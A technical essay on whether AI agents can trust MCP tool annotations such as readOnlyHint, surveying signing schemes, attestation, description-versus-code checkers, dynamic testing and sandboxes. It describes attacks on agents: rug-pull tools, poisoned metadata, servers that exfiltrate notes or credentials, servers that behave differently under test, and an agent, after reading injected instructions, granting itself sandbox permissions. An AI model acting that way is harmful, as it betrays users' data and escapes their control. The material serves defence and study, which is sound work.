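Build provenance records which source a build service used, which process it followed and the fingerprint of the resulting package. The in-toto project defines a common format for such records, in which a signer identifies a file by its fingerprint and states facts about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines how hard the record should be to forge. Its first build level only requires provenance to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps.

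Stacklok uses such records, along with signatures, to match the container images in its registry to their source.

The XZ backdoor shows what provenance can add to a signature. In 2024 a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, published signed releases that contained hidden malicious code. The script that activated the code was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, so a build made directly from the repository would have left it out. But the maintainer could also change the repository, and had already hidden other parts of the attack among its test files. If the maintainer had added the script to the repository too, accurate provenance would have traced the release to malicious source.

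Dependencies cause a similar problem for honest authors. If the Postman build that installed infected packages had included the infected code in a package it produced, that package's provenance could still have named the right repository, commit and build service.

### ETDI and the proposals of 2026

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, combined signatures with pinning and renewed consent. Under their proposal, a host handles a tool definition as follows:

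- If the signature is invalid, the host rejects the tool.
- If the tool or its version number is new, the host asks the user to approve it.
- If the version number is the same but the content has changed, the host records possible tampering and asks again.
- If the version number is lower than the approved one, the host records a warning, and its designer decides what happens next.

In the last case, the sample code accepts the older definition and stores it as approved unless the designer adds a rule to prevent this. An attacker could use this to bring back a signed `readOnlyHint: true` that the author had since corrected.

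ETDI is meant to stop "rug pulls", in which a provider makes a tool harmful after users have approved it. The paper's example is a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them, while its version number stays at 1.0. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that providers include a fingerprint of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests it accepts. Any change to the contract would then require a new version and a new approval. But the wallpaper tool can steal files while accepting the same requests as before, so ETDI would not catch it.

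Two later schemes publish enough detail to compare with it:

| Scheme | What the signature covers | Does it cover `readOnlyHint`? |
|---|---|---|
| ETDI | Name, description, schemas, version and permissions | Not listed |
| Assay | The whole definition | Yes |
| MCPS | Name, description, input schema and, optionally, the author's web origin | No |

Sharif (2026) proposes MCPS in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anybody can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. According to the abstract, signatures cover "the full tool object", but the signing procedure leaves out the annotations. A tool's author could therefore relabel `delete_note` as read-only without invalidating the tool's signature or changing its pinned fingerprint. MCPS also signs each whole message, which stops outsiders from altering a hint on the way to the host, but the server makes that signature itself. The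 August draft relies on MCP's opening handshake, which the July revision of the protocol removed.

In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a server publishes a signed document at a fixed web address, and the host uses it to decide whether to admit the server as a whole. Clearance for individual tools may come in a later version. Public servers don't publish these documents yet, so for now the host relies on a locally signed substitute. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* presents another signing scheme and claims that it prevents attacks by compromised or malicious servers. The claim holds only if the attacker doesn't have the signing key, but the owner of a malicious server does have it.

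All of these are proposals or add-ons. The Model Context Protocol post listed five annotation proposals as open in March 2026, and judging by their titles, none was about signing. The proposal for published fingerprints was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar.

### What signed and pinned definitions stop

Suppose the notes server's author signs whole definitions, hints included, and the host pins them.

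| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A stranger copies the server's name and definitions | The host rejects the copy, if it knows the author's key and ties it to the server's address |
| A compromised gateway changes a hint on its way to the host | The signature fails |
| The author relabels `delete_note` as read-only after approval | The host notices and can ask the user again |
| A thief signs with the author's stolen key | The signature succeeds |
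| The author signs a hint that was false from the start | The signature and the pin both succeed |
| The author changes the code and leaves the definition alone | The signature and the pin both succeed |

Malicious authors can sign their tools too. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the backdoored version with the same key as the clean ones. Sharif therefore warns implementers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

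Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built and tested such a tool. It correctly extracts text from documents, but hidden code also keeps a salary sheet from one call and adds it to a later request to an outside text-recognition service, which should receive only an invoice. The publisher's signature covers the whole package, including the hidden code. When the only protections were a signature check and a pinned publisher key, the tool leaked the data in all three trials.

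Requiring signatures could make the remaining hints less reliable. In the invented catalogue of 1,000 tools, authors declared 649 tools read-only, and ten of those were malicious. If a host accepts only signed hints, and all ten malicious authors sign but only 60% of the others do, the host is left with about 393 "read-only" tools, and the malicious share rises from 1.5% to 2.5%. Edelman found the same kind of adverse selection with privacy seals. The effect would disappear if signing became automatic for everyone, but then having a signature would no longer distinguish one author from another.

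A tool's code can also change without malice while its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began responding differently even though their version numbers were fixed, three of them after a reinstall of the same versions. The changes may have been harmless, caused for instance by a change in an outside service or a dependency, but a fingerprint of the definition couldn't have revealed them.

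For a local server, the host can also pin the fingerprint of the package and of every dependency. It can then detect changes to the installed code, but not to code the program downloads after it starts.

### Why a remote reply doesn't identify a build

Now suppose the notes server runs on its author's machines. The author publishes the source, a signed build and its provenance, and a reviewer confirms that `search_notes` in this build never writes. The host calls the tool and receives a list of notes.

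The list doesn't show which program produced it, because the author could quietly run a modified version that copies each query and returns exactly the same bytes. The encrypted connection shows only that the reply came from a machine that holds the key for the server's web domain. A signature on the reply doesn't identify the program either, because the author can give the signing key to the modified version.

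Hardware remote attestation can supply the missing evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine that the processor isolates even from the machine's operator. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the main elements:

1. The hardware computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the code and configuration that the environment starts with.
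2. The host sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the number, using a key that leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The host checks the signature, the number and the measurement.

The random number stops the operator from sending an old report. The host also has to verify that its connection ends inside the attested environment. Otherwise, the operator could keep the reviewed build running to produce reports while another program answered the calls. A common solution is to generate the connection's private key inside the environment and include the matching public key in the report.

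In step 4, the host needs a trusted measurement to compare with. *TrustMee* (2026) uses the Internet Engineering Task Force's term "reference value provider" for whoever supplies it. If the notes server's author fills this role, the host is again relying on the author's word that the measured build is harmless. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce such builds, points out that most users can't audit the source and compile it to get the reference value themselves. A directory or a paid reviewer would have to do it for them.

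Even a perfect match covers only what the server had loaded at startup. The server might load a script from its database an hour later, or pass each query to an outside search service that stores it. The host also has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer.

### Accountability and exact versions

Signing still makes two of the earlier replies to the argument against hints stronger.

Signing makes lying riskier for authors who have something to lose. Without a signature, an author accused of sending a false `readOnlyHint: true` can say that somebody altered the reply. A signed definition makes that excuse much weaker, which makes a penalty more likely and so helps satisfy the deterrence condition. The accuser still needs separate evidence that the tool wrote something, and the author can still claim that a thief took the key. An anonymous author can also generate a new key. MCPS deals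 with this sensibly by giving self-signed identities its lowest trust level, whatever level is claimed.

Signing also lets a reviewer tie a verdict to one exact version. A reviewer who has checked the notes server can sign a statement that `search_notes` never writes in the package with a given fingerprint. A host that relies on the reviewer's key doesn't need to trust the author's. In such a host, the hint carries safety weight only if an independent reviewer has confirmed it.

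The official registry can't currently do this job for tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* found none in the registry's 72,606 version records, because the format has no field for them. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, recommends that reviewers tie their checks to exact content and sweep the whole registry regularly, because checking mainly the servers that have changed before misses too many changes in the others.

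### Proof-carrying code

Every mechanism so far leaves the truth of the hint to somebody's honesty or skill. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a way for a host to check untrusted code without relying on either:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read and write.
2. The author writes a program and a formal proof that it follows the policy.
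3. The host works out from the program itself which logical statement has to be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement.
5. The host runs the program.

The author has to find the proof, which can take a lot of effort, while the host only has to check it, which is mechanical. The host doesn't need a signature or need to know who the author is. If an attacker alters the program, either the proof no longer fits and the host rejects the program, or the proof still holds and the altered program also follows the policy.

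In a 1996 experiment, Necula and Peter Lee applied the method to packet filters, small programs that an operating system uses to select network traffic. Checking each proof took one to three milliseconds, after which the filters ran at full speed with no safety checks.

A proof of this kind would make tool authors like Milgrom's salesman, who can stay silent but can't lie. If a tool declared `readOnlyHint: true`, a client could then safely remove a dialog that exists only to prevent writes, even if the tool's author were malicious. The proof would not justify removing a safeguard against leaks, because a policy about writes doesn't cover leaks.

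Packet filters are easy to write proofs for because they are short, they run on the host's own machine, and their policy concerns memory, which has a precise mathematical description. A typical MCP tool has none of these advantages. The notes server might depend on a hundred libraries, and a proof would have to cover all the code that could affect a write. If the server is remote, the host doesn't have the program and can't check a proof against it without something like hardware attestation.

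The greatest difficulty is that most useful tools act through other services. Suppose the author proves that `search_notes` sends only search requests to a database. Whether the tool is read-only then depends on what the database does with them. An ordinary-looking query can call a stored function that deletes rows, and many services log every search. Proving that the tool is read-only would also require a formal model of the service and evidence that the service matches it. For a commercial email or payment service, the host has neither the code nor a proof, so the most it can establish is that the tool is read-only if the service behaves as its operator claims.

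## Comparing what a tool declares with what it does

A proof would show that `search_notes` never writes, but few tools will come with one. It is much easier to look for a counterexample by searching the tool's code for a write, or by calling the tool and checking whether anything changes. One confirmed write shows that `readOnlyHint: true` is false.

### What counts as a mismatch

Yutao Shi and colleagues at Fudan University give a formal definition in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. Let Φ be a tool's functionality and Ψ the set of its effects on the environment, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. The tool has a mismatch if

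(Φ claimed ≠ Φ actual) or (Ψ actual ⊈ Ψ claimed)

The second condition holds when the tool has at least one effect that its developer didn't disclose. In the researchers' example, a weather tool also saves each city in a history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have harmless reasons for these extra actions, but the description mentions only the weather.

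Under the two conditions, a tool has a mismatch if it does less than its author claims, but not if it has fewer effects than its author disclosed. An unnecessary warning therefore passes, much as it does under the one-way rule.

For safety, undisclosed effects usually matter more than overclaimed features. If an author wrongly claims that `search_notes` also searches attachments, the user gets poor results and can see that something is missing. If the tool uploads each query to a third party without disclosing it, the results still look normal, and the host may have skipped a safeguard because it didn't expect the upload.

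Claims about safeguards are an exception. One tool in the study submits orders to an exchange. Its author wrote that the user must approve each order first, but the code submits the order immediately. This mismatch counts as an overclaimed feature, but it could cost the user a lot of money.

### How DCIChecker compares descriptions with code

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker, which works in two stages. It first collects the code behind each tool:

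1. It finds the tools in a server's Python source by looking for four common ways of registering them.
2. It starts at each tool's main function and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep.
3. It lists calls that often have side effects, such as network requests and file deletions, with their arguments where it can work them out.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judges the result:

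4. The program asks the model whether the description and the code are consistent.
5. It separately asks whether they are inconsistent.
6. If the two answers differ, even just about the type of mismatch, the model reads both explanations and arbitrates.

Steps 4 and 5 require the same information, so an ideal judge would give the same answer to both. The model's answers differ because they tend to follow the question's framing. The researchers measured this effect on 400 real tools they had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of flagged tools that have a mismatch, and recall is the share of mismatches that the program flags.

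| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse question only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

A reviewer who only asked a model whether a description matched the code would therefore have missed more than half of the mismatches.

The 97.5% figure probably overstates DCIChecker's recall in ordinary use. The researchers checked 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had cleared, whereas in the full collection it cleared about eight times as many as it flagged. Five of the 200 cleared tools, or 2.5%, had a mismatch. If that rate applies to all 15,123 cleared tools, DCIChecker missed about 378 mismatches and its recall was about 83%. Because this estimate rests on only five misses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

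DCIChecker also doesn't follow calls into outside libraries. At the third level, 43.3% of the remaining calls went to such libraries, compared with 4.7% to other functions in the project. If `search_notes` calls a library that writes to disk, the model receives the name of the call but not the library's code.

### How common mismatches are

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and flagged 1,907 of the tools (9.93%) as having descriptions that didn't match their code. But 2,170 tools had no description to compare, and among the other 17,030 the flagged share was 11.2%. Correcting for estimated misses and false alarms raises that share to about 13%.

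Mismatched functionality accounted for 75.2% of the flagged tools, and overclaimed features alone for 35.4%. The remaining 24.8% (about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those with a description) had undeclared side effects. The true share with undeclared effects could be higher, because the totals count each tool only under its main type. The exchange tool, for example, has both an overclaimed feature and an undeclared change of state.

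Many of these mismatches look like carelessness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 servers and found that 3,449 had a wrong description of a parameter's meaning. They also found that when several servers did the same job, language models picked the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, compared with a baseline of 20%. This preference may tempt developers to advertise unfinished features, although the experiment doesn't seem to have tested false claims.

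*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code before DCIChecker did, using a program called MCPDiff. Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiff from the published method, and their version caught 90 of the 197 real mismatches in the hand-labelled set, though the original might do better.

### Descriptions are not hints

DCIChecker compares a tool's code only with its name, input schema and description, so the 9.93% figure doesn't measure how often hints are wrong. Suppose a developer describes `delete_note` as "Delete one note permanently" and marks it `readOnlyHint: true`. DCIChecker would clear the tool because the description is accurate, even though the hint is false.

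Researchers could adapt the method by replacing the description with the sentence "this tool does not modify its environment" and asking the same two questions. This narrower claim might be easier to judge, though the model would still need a rule on whether writing to a query log counts as a modification.

Yao and colleagues, whose estimates of false waivers were discussed earlier, examined hints and code together. To test their two labelling models on cases with known answers, they copied 23 repositories, edited the confirmation code or hints of 20 tools, and left four tools unchanged. Some edits were hard to spot, such as a change in a helper function or in a class that several tools shared. Both models labelled all 24 tools correctly. This is good evidence that models can follow ordinary code across several files, but the edits didn't imitate an author trying to mislead the reader.

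### Watching a tool run

A tester without usable source code can still run a local server and watch it. For the notes server, a simple test might go like this:

1. The tester starts the server in an isolated container with a database of invented notes.
2. The tester takes a snapshot of the files and the database.
3. The tester calls `search_notes` with the phrase "Lisbon".
4. The tester takes a second snapshot and compares the two.
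5. The tester reads a log of the files that the server opened and the connections it made during the call.

The snapshots would show a new row in a query history table. But if the server copied a note to another machine, nothing in the container would change, so the tester also needs the log to detect the copying.

A log of the network addresses a server contacts is not always enough. `postmark-mcp` was supposed to contact Postmark, so its connections would have looked normal, and the blind-copy address was inside the request. The test environment in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) has a recorder between the servers and the outside services they call. Such a recorder could have exposed the theft if it kept the contents of each request and somebody compared them with the tool call's arguments.

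Run-time testing also covers dependencies, because they run with the rest of the code, and it depends less on the programming language. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tried static and run-time analysis on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Only run-time analysis detected all nine, regardless of language. Nine servers with planted flaws are a small and fairly easy test, though.

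| | Reading the code | Watching calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely used branches | Visible | Visible only if a test call triggers them |
| Code in dependencies | Often left out | Runs with the rest |
| What a finding amounts to | A suspicion that may be wrong | A recorded event |
| Main practical obstacle | The source may be unavailable | The server may not start |

It is often hard to scan a server at all. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to test servers from 100 repositories but completed even a shallow scan for only 35. Their program plants recognisable strings in files, settings and tool arguments, then looks for them in the text that the server returns to the model. In a second pass, it ran servers from 33 repositories and found planted strings in the output of 12. Some of these cases may be harmless, since a search tool that repeats the user's phrase would also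 count.

Tan and colleagues' program also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest deleting or writing, to avoid doing damage. That is sensible when a tester can't fully isolate the server, but the program would then skip a tool called `delete_old_notes` that its author has marked read-only. A checker should flag that contradiction without running the tool.

Reading a tool's source code and running the tool work better together than either does alone. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a program first searches the source for suspicious file access and infers which files each tool should need. It uses those findings to choose which calls to replay against fake credentials, then checks what the tool reads and returns to see whether the suspicion was right.

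### What 300 clean calls can show

Suppose a tester makes 300 calls to `search_notes` and none of them writes anything. If the tool writes on a fraction p of calls, and the calls are independent, the chance of n clean calls in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the 95% upper limit on p, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the tool wrote on more than about 1% of calls, a test of 300 calls would have less than a 5% chance of showing no writes.

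| Clean calls | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the possible harm. In the earlier game, skipping the prompt made sense when fewer than 5% of calls were dangerous, and 59 clean calls are enough to support a rate below that. If a dangerous call is 20,000 times as bad for the user as a prompt, the threshold falls to 0.005% and the tester needs about 60,000 clean calls. Testing alone can therefore justify skipping prompts that guard against small losses, but ruling out rare disasters this way is slow.

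The calls must also be a fair sample of what users do. Repeating the search for "Lisbon" 300 times is closer to one test than to 300. An honest author's tool might rebuild its index on the first search of each day, and a tester who made all 300 calls in one afternoon would have at most one chance to see the rebuild.

### Servers that behave differently for different callers

The bound assumes that the tester's calls and the user's calls have the same failure rate, but a server's behaviour can depend on who is calling or when. If it never writes during tests, its failure rate for the tester is zero, and clean test calls put no limit on its failure rate for users, whether there are 300 or 300,000.

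A tool can behave differently in testing and in use without any malice from its developer. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default ask the user, through the host, to confirm a destructive action. If the host can't pass the question on, only 38 refuse to act. Another 30 go ahead, and 100 accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself. A tester whose host supports such questions would see a confirmation request from all 168, while users of many other hosts would never get one. Testing with several hosts would expose this difference, because the developers aren't hiding it.

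A malicious author can deliberately make a tool behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so tests that find no mismatch are much weaker evidence against malice than against carelessness. Testers can make their calls look more like ordinary use, but they can't be sure they have succeeded.

A host could instead monitor its users' real calls, so that the sample it checks consists of the calls that matter. However, unless something also blocked harmful writes, the host would discover the first one only after it had happened.

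### What stays hidden on a remote server

Snapshots and file logs require access to the machine running the server. About half of the servers that Trofimov and Novikov found in the official registry had a remote address, and a tester who connects to a remote server sees only its replies. Even if the source code is public, the operator may be running different code.

Live tests still find some problems. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports full dynamic tests of 414 internet-facing servers, and 68 of the vulnerabilities found received entries in GitHub's advisory database. The paper notes that source code and registry entries can't show how an operator has configured a particular deployment or whether it enforces access control. An outsider can test access control by sending a request that the server should refuse, but no similar request reveals whether the server keeps a copy of each query.

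A tester can make a limited check through the server itself by listing all the notes, running a search and listing the notes again. This would catch an honest author's mistake. But the same server produces both lists, so the second list could still include a note that a malicious server had deleted. A separate source is better. If a stranger's server works with the user's account at a well-known company, that company's records may show what the server changed. Postmark's records of sent messages, for instance, might have shown the extra recipient.

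Testers can also plant bait, such as a note with an email address that nobody else knows. A message to that address would be strong evidence of a leak. If no message arrives, the tester learns little, because a thief may have stored the note without using it.

### Why no checker works for every program

Full access to the code wouldn't guarantee an answer either. Suppose a checker could tell, for every tool, whether it ever deletes a note. For any program P that only calculates, we could build a tool that runs P and then deletes a note. The tool deletes a note if and only if P eventually finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

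The result rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but a checker can be useful without meeting that standard. A cautious checker could approve a tool only when it can show that no part of the code can write, and treat every other tool as unsafe. It would reject some harmless tools, so their users would see an unnecessary dialog. For most MCP tools, unavailable code and reliance on outside services are probably bigger obstacles than Turing's theorem.

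### A hint gives the checker something to disprove

If a tester sees `search_notes` add a row to a database and the author has made no claim about writes, it isn't clear that anything is wrong. If the author has set `readOnlyHint: true`, that one write shows the hint is false, though no number of calls without writes could prove it true.

A vague description gives little to compare with a tool's behaviour. One tool in Shi and colleagues' study had the description "Process some data", which fits nearly any behaviour. Vague descriptions were also the hardest type of problem for DCIChecker to catch. It caught 26 of 40 planted examples, compared with all 40 planted data leaks and 39 of 40 undeclared changes of state.

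Each of the waiving hints makes a claim that a tester could refute:

| Hint | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Any change between the two snapshots that the call caused |
| `destructiveHint: false` | A note that the call removed or overwrote |
| `idempotentHint: true` | A second identical call that changes something further |
| `openWorldHint: false` | A connection to an outside service that the tool's stated purpose doesn't cover |

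Cautionary values are much harder to refute than reassuring ones. `destructiveHint: true` means only that a tool may be destructive, so a harmless call doesn't contradict it. This difference helps a host, because it has most reason to doubt the reassuring values.

Many tool authors declare no hints, which leaves a checker nothing to compare with the tool's behavior. In the data from Trofimov and Novikov, 26.0% of remote tools carried no hints, and the share rose to 47.2% when the researchers left out the one publisher that supplied nearly half of all the tools. A host can encourage authors to declare hints by skipping dialogs only for tools that carry a waiving hint and have passed a check. Authors who want to avoid the dialog then have to make a claim that somebody can test.

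A hint that testing proves false is also evidence about its author. In the invented catalogue of 1,000 tools, 49 of the 649 tools declared read-only can write, and ten of those 49 are malicious. If a tester finds one of these 49 at random, the chance that its author is malicious rises from 1.5% to about 20%. Carelessness is still the more likely explanation, but a 20% chance of malice is more than enough reason to stop skipping dialogs for that author's other tools until somebody has checked them.

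The type of effect is more informative. Suppose eight of the ten malicious tools send notes to an undisclosed address, while only one of the 39 careless ones does. A tool caught doing this has an 89% chance of being malicious, whereas an undeclared query log is probably a mistake.

Mismatches also tend to cluster on certain servers. In Shi and colleagues' study, 8.27% of the servers contained 60.3% of the mismatched tools. This may partly be because some servers have more tools, since the figures don't adjust for server size. But on servers with more than one mismatched tool, about two thirds of those tools had the server's most common type of mismatch. The researchers suggest shared templates and habits may be the cause. A tester who finds an undeclared write in `search_notes` should therefore check the server's other tools for the same problem.

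Accusing an author requires stronger evidence than adding a dialog. At a precision of 96%, about 76 of the 1,907 tools that DCIChecker flagged have no mismatch, so a directory that delisted authors based on flags alone would punish some honest ones. The directory could instead test each flagged tool and try to reproduce the suspected effect. An accusation needs separate evidence even when the author has signed the hint, and a write recorded during the test would provide it.

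## Confinement that makes a declaration true

A recorded write shows that a hint is false, but only after the tool has made the change. A host can prevent the write by treating `readOnlyHint: true` as the author's consent to run the tool without write access. If the hint is accurate, the tool works as before, because it never needed that access. If the hint is false, the operating system blocks the write and the call fails.

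This removes the third premise of the argument against hints, that an author who wants a harmful call to pass will declare the tool safe. A `search_notes` tool that secretly deletes notes can still be sent with `readOnlyHint: true`, and the host will still skip the dialog, but the hint now also removes the access the deletion needs.

In the game with 100 servers, suppose all ten dangerous tools have malicious authors and the danger is an unwanted write. Without confinement, the user lost 1,000 if the host relied on the hint and 500 if it prompted on every call. With confinement, a dangerous tool's call fails if its author sends the hint, and the host prompts if the author leaves it out. If a failed call is as bad for the user as a prompt, the total loss is 50 either way. The malicious authors gain nothing by lying, and the 90 safe tools run without a prompt.

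Confinement also exposes careless mistakes. If an author forgets that `search_notes` stores each query, the search produces an error that users will report. Without confinement, the tool would keep storing queries and probably nobody would notice.

### The notes server without write access

Suppose the notes server runs on the user's machine and keeps the notes in a folder. To run `search_notes` without a dialog, the host could:

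1. Start the server in a sandbox where it can read its program files and the notes folder but can't write to either (a read-only mount).
2. Block all network connections.
3. Give the server an empty scratch directory and delete the contents after the call.
4. Withhold all passwords and API keys. If the notes are in a database, the host supplies a login that can read but not write.

The scratch directory is there because many harmless programs write caches, lock files or temporary copies, and some crash if they can't. If the server keeps its query history there, the history disappears after the call and the tool becomes read-only in effect.

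The network block prevents theft, but the read-only mount does not. Anthropic uses both kinds of limit in Claude Code for a similar reason. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It could also escape the sandbox and regain network access if there were no file isolation.

Users of Visual Studio Code can set up much of this themselves. With the fields in VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the notes server's entry might look like this:

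```json
{
  "servers": {
    "notes": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["notes-server.js"],
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": {
          "allowWrite": ["/tmp/notes-scratch"],
          "denyRead": ["${userHome}/.ssh"]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server can write only to the scratch directory, and it has no network access because the entry lists no allowed domains. But the format has a rule for denying reads and none for allowing them, so the server can apparently read any file the user hasn't excluded.

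### Which hints a host can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a forbidden step. File permissions and firewalls work this way. Such a mechanism sees only the run in progress, so it doesn't know what the program will do next or would have done with other data. A policy therefore has to meet three conditions:

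- The mechanism can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with others.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, because they require that some bad thing never happens. "Never writes" is a safety property because the first attempted write breaks it, whatever happens afterwards or in other runs. "Never connects out" is another. Schneider shows that mechanisms used together enforce all their policies at once, so a read-only mount and a network block don't interfere with each other.

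Idempotence fails the first condition. To know whether a call is idempotent, the host has to compare the notes after one call with the notes after two. It can't do this after only one call, which is when it most needs the answer because it is deciding whether to retry.

The host could refuse every write during a repeated call, which is a rule about a single run. But this rule is stricter than idempotence. If the user deleted a note, restored it and then tried to delete it again, the rule would block the second deletion.

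Copy-on-write works better for local files. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that captures a program's file changes separately, then applies or discards them. If a call breaks off halfway, the host can discard its changes and start again from the original files, so the retry is safe even if the tool isn't idempotent. The host can't discard a payment that has already reached a bank, so the payment service has to recognise the repeated request, for example by an identifier that stays the same across retries.

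Confidentiality, like idempotence, is hard to enforce because no single run is enough to show a violation. A request to an outside service leaks a note if a different note would have led to a different request. Schneider points out that a monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that also prevents the leak, such as forbidding all messages after the program has read a file.

| Hint | Restriction that enforces it | What the restriction leaves open |
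|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Read-only mount, temporary scratch directory and credentials that can only read | Copying data out, if the network is open |
| `destructiveHint: false` | A login that can add records but not change or delete them | Harmful additions, such as an unwanted email |
| `idempotentHint: true` | No exact rule for one run; the host discards a failed attempt, or the service ignores repeats | Effects on services that don't recognise repeats |
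| `openWorldHint: false` | No network, or only a short list of fixed addresses | Strangers' text that is already in the notes |

Cautionary values aren't in the table because they give the host no behaviour to prevent.

The second row is easier to enforce in a database than in a folder. Many databases have separate permissions for adding and deleting, whereas simple file sandboxes often treat all writing alike.

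### AgentBound and its manifests

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that confines servers using a more detailed declaration than MCP's hints. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. The user approves particular folders and addresses, and the system runs the server in a Docker container that blocks everything else. The server's code doesn't have to change.

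To see what servers need, the researchers had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation:

| Capability | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Connect to the network | 83.1% |
| Read environment variables (settings that often include API keys) | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |

About half of these servers could therefore run without write access to the user's files, but only about one in six could run without network access.

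Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 of the servers by hand. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries, but 20 of the servers had at least one difference. Bühler and colleagues report that 23 of the 29 differences were capabilities missing from the generated manifests. Such an omission would break an honest server until somebody corrected it. The researchers also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and report that 80.9% were accurate. That figure seems to rest on only 21 clear answers, 17 of which accepted the manifest, because most developers didn't reply.

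In tests with five servers on two machines, the container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to startup time. After that, common operations took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on macOS and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Debian Linux. An agent usually starts a server once and then waits much longer for the model, so few users would notice the delay.

Bühler and colleagues then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight of the attacks and part of a ninth. For example, a Google Maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address couldn't connect to it because the container allowed connections only to Google's. AgentBound didn't stop a database attack that used only the access the server legitimately needed.

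These results may be too favourable because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves or generated them from harmless versions of the servers. A malicious author would list the attacker's address in the manifest as one the server needs, and the protection would then depend on the user refusing it.

AgentBound also installs the server's package inside the container before it closes the network. An installation script that steals data, as the worm in Postman's packages did, could therefore run while the network was still open. The damage would depend on which files and keys were already in the container.

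### Wassette and operating-system sandboxes

Most operating systems give a program all the access of the user who starts it. By contrast, a program in the portable WebAssembly format starts with no access to the outside world if it uses the standard WASI interface, and it can do only what the host grants, according to WASI's *Security*.

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes a system that runs MCP tools this way. In its demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the agent first requests permission to connect to that page's domain. Microsoft admits that agents sometimes need a hint from the user to fix permission errors.

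Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* says Wassette offers tools such as `grant-network-permission` for changing permissions during a session. In the demonstration, GitHub Copilot asks the user before granting anything. In a host with no approval step, a model that has read an attacker's instructions could presumably expand the sandbox's permissions without the user's approval.

The main barrier to adopting Wassette is that developers would have to rewrite existing servers to run in it. Tan and colleagues met the same problem in their testing program, which confines tools with WASI where it can. For ordinary servers, they recommend adding an operating-system sandbox such as Docker or Bubblewrap.

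Wang and Zheng's Sandlock runs ordinary Linux programs without administrator rights. It uses the Linux kernel's Landlock feature to restrict access to files and the network, and its seccomp feature to block chosen requests to the kernel. In a preliminary test, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup and had no measurable effect on the speed of a database. It does not start on Linux versions older than 6.12, which is safer than silently applying weaker limits.

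| System | What shares one policy | Do existing servers run unchanged? | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | A server | Yes | 90–430 ms at startup, under 1 ms per operation |
| Wassette | A WebAssembly component, which may hold several tools | No | No figures |
| Sandlock | A command, or one stage of a pipeline | Yes, on recent Linux | About 5 ms at startup |
| VS Code | A local server | Yes, on macOS and Linux | No figures |

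None of these measurements shows how often confinement breaks honest tools in daily use, but it can happen. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025), a paper on shared research computers, warns that a program may crash in a container-style sandbox if the administrator forgets to include a library or system folder it needs.

### VS Code's exemption from prompts

VS Code automatically approves every tool call to a server that runs in its sandbox because, according to its reference, the server runs in a controlled environment. Yao and colleagues found this exemption in the source code, along with a separate one for tools marked read-only.

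Neither exemption is quite the exchange described above, in which the author gives up write access and the host gives up the dialog. The sandbox exemption ignores the hint and doesn't depend on what the sandbox allows. The hint exemption doesn't require a sandbox. For `delete_note` under the default approval settings, the combinations are:

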